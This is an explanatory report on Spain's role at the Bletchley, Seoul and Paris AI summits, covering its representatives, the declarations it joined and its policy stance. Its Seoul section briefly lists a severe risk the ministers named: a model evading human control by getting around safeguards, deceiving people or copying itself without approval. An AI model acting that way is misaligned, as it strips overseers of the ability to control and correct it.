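# Spain under Pedro Sánchez at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

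## What are the AI summits, and who represented Spain at them?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park, north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the UK hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France and India chaired the third in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. New Delhi hosted the fourth in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host the next in 2027. Spain, under Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, joined the broad declaration at each of the first three summits, but it is harder to establish who represented the country at them.

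### From Bletchley to Geneva

Rishi Sunak's government named the first meeting the AI Safety Summit and focused it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists five objectives: a shared understanding of the risks; a process for international cooperation on them; safety measures for individual organisations to take; joint research (including on how to evaluate what a model can do); and a demonstration that safe development would let people use AI for good. About 150 representatives attended.

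On 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, participants split into eight roundtables, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises one by one. Four covered kinds of risk, from misuse to loss of control, and four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The same day, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised the risks of frontier AI and committed to cooperating on them.

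A smaller group met on 2 November. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's statement on government testing of new models (the "Safety Testing Statement"), lists the participants as leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the UK and the EU, together with ten AI companies. Spain was one of 18 countries, out of the 28 behind the Bletchley Declaration, that were not in the group. The list of parties in ESMARTCITY (2023), a Spanish trade outlet, shows that the others included China, India, Brazil, the Netherlands and Ireland.

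On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit, British ministers chaired three more roundtables in addition to the leaders' session. The UK government's second *AI Safety Summit 2023* paper (2023) summarises these roundtables, including one at which ministers raised the danger of deepfakes in the coming year's elections. A country outside the leaders' session could therefore still have taken part in meetings at Bletchley that day.

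The hosts kept the two tiers in Seoul and separated them further. *AI Seoul Summit to be held in May 2024* announced that South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Sunak would lead a virtual session for leaders, and that digital ministers would then meet in person. At the leaders' session on 21 May, ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration; Spain was not among them. At the ministers' session the next day, 27 countries, including Spain, and the EU agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. China was again in the wider tier; Le Grand Continent reported on the first day that it was due to take part in the ministers' session. The agenda had also begun to widen to include innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, as the title of the UK government's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (2024) indicates.

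France called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, a name that no longer included the word "safety". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) presented AI as a technology that could revolutionise health, education and labour, but acknowledged that its rapid spread also brought difficulties. The summit had far more participants than Bletchley. They came from more than 100 countries, according to the Paris Statement, the summit's general declaration, in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). Análisis Urbano reported on the closing day that sixty countries and supranational bodies had joined the statement. All 27 EU member states joined, but the United States and the UK did not.

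India, the co-chair in Paris, then held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where Sánchez gave a speech on 19 February 2026.

### What kind of texts these are

The summit declarations are political texts that no court can enforce. A government that joins one publicly states an intention, and other governments can only remind it of that intention.

The organisers' own wording also suggests that the commitments were not legally binding. The UK government's summary of Bletchley records a suggestion from several participants that "existing voluntary commitments" would in due course need a legal or regulatory footing. The French version of the Paris Statement, published by CNW as *Déclaration sur l'intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive*, likewise takes note of the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, though this may refer partly to promises AI companies made there. The wording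 is clearer for the countries in Bletchley's smaller group, which committed themselves to develop state-led testing and safety research "depending on their circumstances". This leaves each government to decide how much to do.

Binding rules on AI come from bodies other than the summits. On 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened, the Council of Europe adopted what Le Grand Continent described as the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU AI Act applies in Spain whatever Spain agrees to at a summit.

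### Who was responsible for AI in Madrid

The two relevant posts in the Spanish government are the minister in charge of digital policy and, one rank below, the secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence. The three summits took place within fifteen months, and a different pair of people held these posts at each one.

At the time of Bletchley, the minister was Nadia Calviño, who was also first vice-president of the government and ran economic policy. Her secretary of state was Carme Artigas, who had held the post since January 2020 and led negotiations on the EU AI Act during Spain's presidency of the EU, according to South Summit's speaker biography, *Carme Artigas*. Artigas left on 27 December 2023, the date of the decree in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (*Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre*, 2023).

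Spain had a caretaker government when it joined the Bletchley Declaration. After the general election of July 2023, King Felipe VI signed the decree published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado as *Real Decreto 694/2023, de 24 de julio* (2023), which ended Sánchez's term and kept him in office *en funciones*, in an acting capacity, until a new prime minister took over. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 695/2023, de 24 de julio* (2023) put Calviño and the other ministers in the same position. On 16 November, two weeks after the Bletchley summit closed, Congress gave Sánchez its confidence by an absolute majority in the first vote, and the king reappointed him the same day, as the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 828/2023, de 16 de noviembre* (2023) records.

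José Luis Escrivá was minister of digital transformation in the cabinet of 20 November 2023 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2023). His secretary of state, Mayte Ledo, was in office by February 2024, when Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation publicised her part in a UNESCO forum on the ethics of AI (*The Secretary of State for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence participates*, 2024). Both still held their posts when ministers met in Seoul that May.

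Óscar López had replaced Escrivá as minister by 24 September 2024. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (2024), which López signed as minister that day, appointed María González Veracruz secretary of state. ESMARTCITY reported that she replaced Ledo and had held the parallel post for telecommunications since October 2022. The Paris summit opened less than five months after her appointment. López was still minister in May 2025, when the government gathered its international AI advisers in Madrid, according to *El Gobierno reúne a su Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

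### Who went

Héctor Gómez, who attended the Paris summit, is the only Spanish representative documented by name so far at any of the three summits. He was Spain's ambassador to the United Nations and held neither of the two AI posts, which is a good reason not to assume that the responsible minister attended the other two summits.

| Summit | Minister and secretary of state | Documented delegate | Text Spain joined |
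|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Nadia Calviño (acting); Carme Artigas | None by name | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | José Luis Escrivá; Mayte Ledo | None by name | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Óscar López; María González Veracruz | Héctor Gómez, ambassador to the UN | Paris Statement |

The evidence indicates that Spain attended the Bletchley summit but does not identify who represented it. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees dated 31 October, includes Spain among 27 foreign governments but gives no individual names. The list was issued on the eve of the summit, so it shows only whom the hosts expected. It includes New Zealand, which is not a party to the Bletchley Declaration, and omits Chile, which is. Spain appears in both documents, and the Declaration's full title describes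 its parties as the countries attending the summit.

The delegate's rank is less certain. *Scaling the summit*, a volunteer's account from the British government agency FCDO Services, refers to "senior representatives from 28 countries", which could mean ministers, secretaries of state or ambassadors. The first day's eight chairs included ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK, but nobody from the Spanish government.

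Sources connect both Calviño and Artigas to the Bletchley summit but don't show that either attended. Six days after it closed, Calviño opened a different AI conference in Brussels, where she welcomed the British summit as one of several useful initiatives and mentioned that it had brought together representatives of the United States and China (ANSA, 2023). La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023), a government release of 17 November, lists the summit among recent developments, along with a new UN advisory body on AI with Artigas as co-chair. Her South Summit biography mentions the UN role and the EU AI Act but not Bletchley, though short biographies omit a great deal.

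The leaders at the Seoul summit met by video without Spain, so a Spanish delegate would have attended the ministers' session. Representatives of 28 countries and international organisations adopted the ministerial statement there, according to the photograph caption in the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024). Somebody therefore probably represented Spain, but it is unclear from the caption whether that was Escrivá, Ledo, an official or a diplomat.

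The ministry's list of press releases from Ledo's department for spring 2024 does not settle the matter, because it is not a full record of ministerial travel. *Notes de premsa de la Secretaria d'Estat de Digitalització i Intelligència Artificial*, from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, has an entry for 14 May, on the government's new AI strategy, and the next is for 4 June, on a call for research projects, with nothing on Seoul in between. But it also omits the ministry's 31 May release, *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024), about Escrivá's visit to the United States, where he spoke on AI standards at a Spain–United States forum and met the management of Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A trip to Seoul could therefore have gone unlisted too.

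Spain's attendance in Paris is better documented. Gómez took part on both days, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *Ambassador Héctor Gómez participates in the Artificial Intelligence Summit in Paris* (2025). He went with Maritza Chan, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, because the two were jointly steering UN negotiations on AI governance. The ministry does not describe him as the head of a Spanish delegation, and his UN role alone would have been reason enough to attend, so his presence does not show whether López or González Veracruz was also there.

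The evidence mostly suggests that Sánchez did not attend the first two summits. A prime minister would most naturally have joined the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, and Spain was in neither. The FCDO Services volunteer names Sunak, Kamala Harris, Giorgia Meloni and António Guterres among those at Bletchley, but only as examples, so the omission of Sánchez is weak evidence that he was absent.

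The Paris AI summit is easy to confuse with a meeting Sánchez attended at the Élysée Palace on 17 February 2025, six days after the summit ended. That meeting was about the war in Ukraine and European security, according to La Moncloa's *Informal meeting on the situation in Ukraine and security challenges in Europe* (2025). His first documented appearance at a summit in the series was a year later in New Delhi, where a government photograph, La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez* (2026), shows him at the lectern.

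## What did Spain agree to at Bletchley and Seoul?

In both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments recognised many risks and responsibilities but promised relatively little action. Spain agreed to cooperate on research, to develop its own risk-based policies and, in Seoul, to help work out the point at which a model's risks become severe. It did not agree to test any model or to create a new public body.

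### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mainly covers the harm frontier AI could cause if people misuse it deliberately or it acts in ways nobody intended. The countries at the summit were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do. The declaration also covers AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment and health, where the concerns include bias and privacy.

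The countries placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier AI developers, who were to meet it through safety testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, but the Declaration sets no deadline for doing so and no penalty for refusing.

The governments' agenda has two parts. The first is to identify the risks that concern them all, build scientific evidence about them and keep it up to date as models improve. The second is for each country to develop risk-based policies, which include tools for safety testing, more transparency from companies and more expertise in the public sector. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate", and their approaches could differ. Spain was already helping to negotiate the EU AI Act, which sets obligations according to the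 level of risk, so the second part did not require it to change its approach.

The firmest verb in the Declaration is "resolve", which the countries used only for commitments to work together, widen their cooperation, support a network of safety research and continue an international dialogue. They also left the risks loosely defined. Nam (2024) explained in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* that discussions were at an early stage and the countries had different perspectives.

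On 2 November, the day after the Declaration, Spain and the other countries present at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific review of frontier AI, later called the International AI Safety Report. This was the most specific thing Spain agreed to at the summit, and it is not in the Declaration. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said every country had committed to nominate experts for the review. The UK government's summary of that day's ministerial roundtables uses more cautious wording, that countries "should nominate" representatives to the report's advisory panel.

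Sunak said that every nation at the summit had signed the Declaration, and the British government told Parliament that 28 governments had. The text has no signatures, but ends with a list of "the countries represented", which includes Spain. This makes little practical difference, because the commitments are political whether or not countries signed.

### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

Six months later, the Seoul Ministerial Statement went further than the Declaration on external evaluations, severe risks, risk thresholds and cooperation between public institutions.

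An external evaluation is a test of a model by someone other than its developer. At Bletchley, only the smaller group behind the Safety Testing Statement had accepted that governments had a growing role in making sure such tests took place. In Seoul, all 27 countries recognised a weaker "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that companies develop in a country's own territory and that could pose severe risks. None of the ten companies in the Safety Testing Statement was Spanish, and the UK government's official list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes no Spanish company either, so this passage probably required little of Spain at the time.

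The ministers then described two kinds of severe risk:

- **Weapons.** A model could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- **Loss of oversight.** A model could evade human control by getting around safeguards, by manipulating or deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

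These descriptions are much more precise than Bletchley's references to biotechnology and unintended problems of control. The ministers did not name cyberattacks among the severe risks, although cybersecurity had been one of the two fields that most worried the countries at Bletchley. However, they did not present the two risks as a complete list.

The main new element was the plan for risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody acted to reduce them. The ministers planned to identify these thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and to define the capabilities that could make a model so dangerous. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.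 That is accurate, but they agreed only to look for thresholds and did not set any numbers or any rule about what should happen when a model crosses one.

The ministers also planned to share good practice and data for evaluating models, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They would do this through their AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could take part through a regulator such as AESIA, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence.

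Spain's promises in Seoul were firmer on spreading AI's benefits than on safety. On safety, the ministers at the summit wrote that they "recognise", "acknowledge", "aim" and "plan". They used "committed" only in the passages on innovation and inclusivity, where they promised to give small companies and universities easier access to AI resources, to promote AI education and to support advances in the technology.

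Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand were new parties. China still attended the Seoul discussions. Spain is on the list of participants, but eight other countries that joined the statement, including the Netherlands and Mexico, are not. The statement opens in the name of "the Ministers" of each country, but Japan, for one, planned to send a parliamentary vice-minister, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*.

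### What the smaller group agreed without Spain

The same ten countries and the EU stand behind both the Safety Testing Statement and the Seoul Declaration.

| Text | Parties | Spain | Main point on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Shared evidence on risks; national risk-based policies |
| Safety Testing Statement, 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies | No | Governments to build up testing of new models |
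| Seoul Declaration and annex, 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | No | Cooperation between safety institutes and on safety science |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Two severe risks; a plan for risk thresholds |

The Safety Testing Statement was the more practical of the two texts from Bletchley. Its members agreed that models should be tested both before and after release for dangers to national security, public safety and society. According to the UK government's text, they planned to invest in public testing capacity, work towards common methods and explore staff exchanges. They also planned to share results, where it was safe, with other countries where a company was going to deploy the model. Spain was not part of the agreement, but it could have benefited from these shared results because people there use frontier AI.

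In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies. In the annex on safety science, they said they intended to make their technical methods compatible, and suggested sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and developing evaluations together. They also expressed a "shared ambition" for an international network to accelerate this work. *The Paris Summit*, by the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, describes this as a pledge to establish institutes and a network, which is somewhat stronger than the leaders' wording.

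Spain missed more at Bletchley than in Seoul. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three Seoul texts, which makes their overlap easy to see. Spain was outside the proposed network and the plans to share information about individual models and incidents, but it joined the plans to share evaluation data and develop testing guidelines. Only the ministers' text describes severe risks and includes the plan for thresholds, so on those subjects Spain agreed to something more specific than the leaders had the day before.

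### Why Spain was not in the smaller group

The best-supported explanation is that the hosts chose a small group and did not include Spain. In its programme for Bletchley, the UK government announced that Sunak would convene "a small group of governments" on the second day. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed most of the final group as participants in his first session. Spain is not on that list, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits Canada.

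The evidence for Seoul is clearer. According to Nam, South Korea's presidential office said the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia. Nam also reported that Spain would take part in the ministers' session. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024) that Wong joined at the invitation of Yoon and Sunak. A country could join the outcome document without attending, as Australia did, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

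Attendance at Bletchley also seems to have influenced who was invited to Seoul. In The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*, a Korean official said China was absent from the leaders' session because the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the British summit. China had been at Bletchley, so the official probably meant the smaller second-day meeting. If so, Spain's absence from that meeting made an invitation to the leaders' session in Seoul less likely.

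G7 membership explains part of the pattern, including the presence of France, Germany and Italy. All seven members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States) were in the smaller group both times. But the hosts also included Australia, Singapore and South Korea, which are outside the G7, so they could have added Spain too. South Korea's place in Seoul is easy to understand because it was a co-host. No public source explains why the hosts chose the others ahead of Spain.

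British officials also described the second day at Bletchley as a meeting of countries "with shared values" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada interpreted similar language about "like-minded countries" as meaning democracies. That could explain why China was absent, but not why Spain was, since Spain is a democracy with close ties to most of the group. The presence of AI companies does not explain the choice either, because none of the ten that took part came from Italy, Australia or Singapore. Spain's caretaker government might have been a reason not to invite it to Bletchley, but nobody has said it was, and Sánchez was fully back in office by the time of Seoul.

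EU representation is a weak explanation for Spain's absence, because France, Germany and Italy joined all four texts alongside the EU. At Bletchley, the UK government (2023) published separate messages from those three governments and from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who called for widely accepted testing procedures and the investigation of every significant AI incident. The EU's participation still gave Spain an indirect link to the group's work, particularly after the EU announced that its AI Office, a body within the Commission, would act as its safety institute.

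Even the wider tier, which included Spain, was selective. The UK government said in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that it would bring together a small number of countries and other participants that had "already done thinking in this area". By 7 September 2023 it had invited only six of the 27 EU member states, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023): France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The same six joined the Bletchley Declaration. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) indicates that the ministers' session in Seoul was for countries taking part in the International AI Safety Report.

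### Spain's own position in late 2023

At the time of Bletchley, Spain held the EU presidency and so led the member states' side of the negotiations with the European Parliament on the EU AI Act. It hoped to finish the negotiations by the end of the year. At home, the Spanish cabinet approved a decree on 7 November that would let companies try out the future rules in a controlled environment, according to La Moncloa.

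The hardest question in the negotiations concerned foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many tasks, and was closely related to the one in the Safety Testing Statement. The Spanish presidency proposed stricter rules for those with a "high impact", according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), which is critical of industry lobbying, says that this approach, which the Parliament shared, included red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or misbehave) before release and external audits afterwards.

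France, Germany and Italy objected, and the talks deadlocked on 10 November, eight days after all three had joined the Safety Testing Statement. On 18 November they circulated a joint paper arguing that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models, with possible sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

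The three EU countries in the voluntary testing group were resisting legal requirements for the most capable models, while Spain, which was outside the group, was proposing them. The three countries' position may have been consistent, since a government can support voluntary tests and oppose compulsory ones. Spain's proposal may not reflect what Spain itself wanted, because a country holding the presidency has to seek a compromise that the Parliament and other member states can accept. But the proposal does show that Spain's absence from the testing group was not due to a lack of interest in testing frontier models.

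The negotiators reached a deal in December after talks that opened with a 22-hour session. Artigas appeared at the press conference afterwards with the Parliament's two lead negotiators and the EU commissioner Thierry Breton, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Agence Europe reported that she called the agreement "a historical achievement".

In her 8 November speech in Brussels welcoming the Bletchley summit, Calviño said that national rules alone could not guarantee that AI developed in the right direction, because the challenge was global. ANSA reported that she compared it with the nuclear challenge and called for initiatives to bring "all major world powers" in AI into better global governance. She acknowledged that this would be difficult, given the technological race between companies and between powers, and disagreements over how to balance security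 and privacy. Her call to include every major power was closer to the first day at Bletchley, which China attended, than to the smaller meeting on the second.

At a conference in Madrid, Spain also secured a declaration on AI cooperation with 11 other European and Latin American countries: Germany, Belgium, Estonia, Slovenia, Argentina, Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay. La Moncloa announced the declaration on 17 November. Artigas chaired the closed-door session where the countries agreed it, and the European Commission and UNESCO also took part.

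These countries committed to bringing their AI policies and regulations closer before a 2025 summit in Colombia. They would exchange regulatory measures and good practice, hold a regular dialogue and help start-ups test their systems. They also wanted AI to work well in Spanish, Portuguese and other official EU languages. La Moncloa's account mentions human rights and reliable AI but not catastrophic risks or the testing of frontier models. Of the 12 countries, only Spain, Germany and Chile had also joined the Bletchley Declaration.

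## What position did Spain take in Paris?

Spain endorsed the Paris Statement, as did every other EU member state, but it did not help found the summit's public-interest AI initiative or support its coalition on sustainable AI. Around the time of the summit, Spanish leaders talked mainly about the power of American technology companies and Europe's ability to compete with them. They are not known to have raised the risks of frontier AI.

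### The Paris Statement

The agenda in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) was much broader than Bletchley's. The signatories had six priorities:

- to make AI more accessible, so as to narrow digital divides;
- to keep AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- to encourage innovation and avoid market concentration;
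- to use AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets;
- to make AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- to strengthen international cooperation on governance.

A footnote limits the text to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits.

The practical measures were modest. A group of founding countries launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to support shared work on data, computing power, auditing and training. The signatories welcomed an International Energy Agency observatory on AI's energy use and called for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. On governance, they reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's planned scientific panel on AI and its planned global dialogue between governments.

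The signatories devoted one short paragraph to safety. They wrote that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing one specific risk, the threat to "information integrity" (broadly, the reliability of the information people receive).

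The Paris Statement was a step back from what Spain had agreed to in Seoul less than nine months earlier. It mentions neither of the severe risks in the Seoul text, weapons and loss of oversight. It contains no risk thresholds and does not explain what happened to the proposals that ministers had hoped to develop by then. Spain did not withdraw anything it had agreed to in Seoul, but it made no new commitments on severe risks.

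The Spanish government had time to notice the change because the safety paragraph was already in its final form in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that officials sent to member states' delegations on 7 February. Negotiators later revised the passage on governance, dropping a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance and instead taking note of discussions in other international forums. It is not known whether Spain asked for changes to either passage.

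### How many countries signed

Spain is one of the 60 signatories on the Élysée's list, which consists of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The list includes all 27 EU member states, as the Spanish news agency EFE reported. The Prime Minister of Canada published the same 60 names in English.

Some accounts give a total of 61. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", while TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gives 61 countries. The figure may come from the Élysée's first English release, which appears to contain an earlier version of the list. That version has 73 numbered entries because it includes Estonia twice and adds organisations such as UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. It omits Cambodia, which is on the 60-name list. The European Commission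 is entry 61, so some writers may have stopped counting there.

The list was also still open on the day, and the Élysée said more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Spain is on both versions of the list, but the 60-name version is the better one to use. IISD's *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI* gives the same breakdown of 58 countries and two regional bodies.

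### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

The British government thought the text was too weak. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, wrote in a letter to another peer that the UK agreed with much of it but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She added that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

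The British complaint about the text is fair. The signatories wanted to align existing efforts on governance and avoid duplication, but they did not say which body should do what, and they did not discuss national security. But the UK's refusal did not produce a stronger text, and by endorsing the statement Spain at least supported the UN talks that were meant to settle part of the governance question.

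The United States did not give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that American officials objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also mentions the language on diversity, but describes this explanation as speculation.

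Vice-President JD Vance's speech is the best guide to American thinking. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and which he associated with censorship, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which he said burdened small companies. Vance left before the European leaders replied. In his closing address, President Emmanuel Macron said he too wanted to cut red tape, but that regulation was necessary for people to trust AI, DW reported.

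No direct Spanish reply to either refusal is known. The closest came about two weeks later, on 26 February, from Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation. He called Spain an example of how digital regulation and competitiveness could be compatible, according to his ministry's *España es un ejemplo de que regulación digital y competitividad son compatibles* (2025).

He returned to the subject on 2 March, speaking to technology executives and officials in Barcelona. He said that people who called Europe a museum and the European project an obstacle to competitiveness were wrong. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) reported that he presented Spain as proof of a European "third way" that combined growth and welfare. His remarks answer Vance's argument about regulation without naming Vance, and they do not address the British complaint.

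### What Spain's representatives did at the summit

López also spoke at the Paris summit. The Catalan newspaper Ara reported in *US distances itself from AI regulation* (2025) that he called Spain "one of the main European drivers in AI". This makes him a second documented Spanish representative there, alongside Héctor Gómez.

Ara compared López's claim about industry with Spain's small part in the summit's main industrial announcement. About sixty European companies had formed an alliance to invest €150 billion in AI, and the only Spanish one was TravelPerk, a Barcelona business travel company, though Airbus, which is partly Spanish-owned, also took part. Spain had a stronger case in public computing because the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre was one of the EU's "AI factories", which are publicly funded and give researchers and companies computing power.

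Gómez and Costa Rica's Maritza Chan co-facilitated the UN talks on the scientific panel and the global dialogue. In Paris, Gómez held meetings to gather information that could help shape the UN project and took part in a workshop on global governance, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The two ambassadors then travelled to Geneva, where they briefed national delegates alongside Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Amandeep Singh Gill, head of the UN's digital technology office. They also met UN agencies based there and learned about their work on AI.

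A co-facilitator has to find a text that other governments can accept, so Gómez's meetings are little evidence of Spain's own preferences. But they gave Spain a practical role in the part of the Paris agenda that the British government found unclear. Some European officials told the think tank CSIS, which does not identify their countries, that they were considering calling for an end to the summits to focus on existing efforts, including the UN panel. If governments moved the discussion to the UN, Spain would have a more central role than it had at Bletchley or Seoul.

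### The side agreements

Spain was not among the nine founding members of the public-interest AI initiative. The Élysée lists them as Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India.

Spain was also not among the governments that supported the coalition for sustainable AI, which aims to reduce AI's environmental impact and encourage its environmental uses. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (French Ministry of Ecological Transition, 2025) lists ten governments: Chile, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, South Korea, Morocco, Norway and the UK. *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, 2025) does not mention Spain either, although it names the European Commission as a supporter.

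These absences are weak evidence that Spain objected, because only five of the 27 EU member states were in either group. Norway joined the coalition after receiving an invitation, and it is unclear whether Spain received one. Still, the UK rejected the Paris Statement but supported the coalition, and so did more than Spain on one of the statement's priorities.

The main initiative on work was the network of observatories in the Paris Statement. Spain supported the idea by endorsing the statement, but the signatories did not say which countries would set up or run the observatories.

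A separate declaration covered human control of weapons that use AI. According to France's submission to the UN, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, its central commitment was that countries would not allow an autonomous weapon to make a life-or-death decision while operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. France says that 28 countries supported the declaration but does not name them, so it is unclear whether Spain did. A year later, Spain hosted an international summit in A Coruña on the responsible use of military AI, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026).

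### Sánchez's HispanIA 2040 speech

Pedro Sánchez gave his fullest account of what he wanted from AI three weeks before the summit. On 20 January 2025, he gave the closing speech at the Madrid launch of HispanIA 2040, a study by the government's National Office of Foresight and Strategy on how AI could help Spain. La Moncloa published a summary of the speech in English as *Democracy is neither 'one euro, one vote', nor 'one tweet, one vote'* (2025).

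He stressed the political danger most, arguing that technology does not create prosperity by itself and tends to give "more power to the powerful". He accused a Silicon Valley elite of trying to use its control of social networks to direct public debate and government action across the West. He said that democracy meant one person, one vote, and that Europe had to defend it and offer alternatives.

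He proposed instead that Spain build more of its own AI and decide what to use it for. He announced the release of the first models in ALIA, a publicly backed family of models in Spanish and the country's co-official languages. The government was already working on trials of a chatbot for the tax agency and a tool to help doctors diagnose heart failure earlier. Sánchez also promised €150 million to help Spanish companies adopt AI.

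Much of the speech was about AI's benefits. Sánchez cited the study's estimates that AI could let each doctor in a health centre see five more patients a day and shorten waits for hospital specialists by 22 days. It could also free teachers from a full day of paperwork each week. He said AI would make Spain's cyber defences more reliable and help the authorities monitor borders and assess risk in cases of gender-based violence. He concluded that Spain saw AI as "an opportunity rather than a threat".

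Sánchez said that current AI had many limitations and biases, and that it would probably never have a conscience or a moral sense. But La Moncloa's summary includes nothing about frontier AI risks such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. He may have mentioned them in passing, but they were clearly not a main theme.

He repeated his political criticism a few days later. According to The Diplomat in Spain, he said that social networks were polarising debate and spreading disinformation through altered images and fake news, and that technology millionaires wanted "to end democracy".

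Two of Sánchez's concerns, disinformation and concentrated power, also appear in the Paris Statement, which mentions the risk to information integrity and the aim of avoiding market concentration. There is no evidence that Spain was responsible for either passage, but the text suited his priorities better than the Seoul clauses on severe risks did. Sánchez thought the owners of social networks threatened democracy, whereas Vance thought the threat to free speech came from European efforts to regulate the networks.

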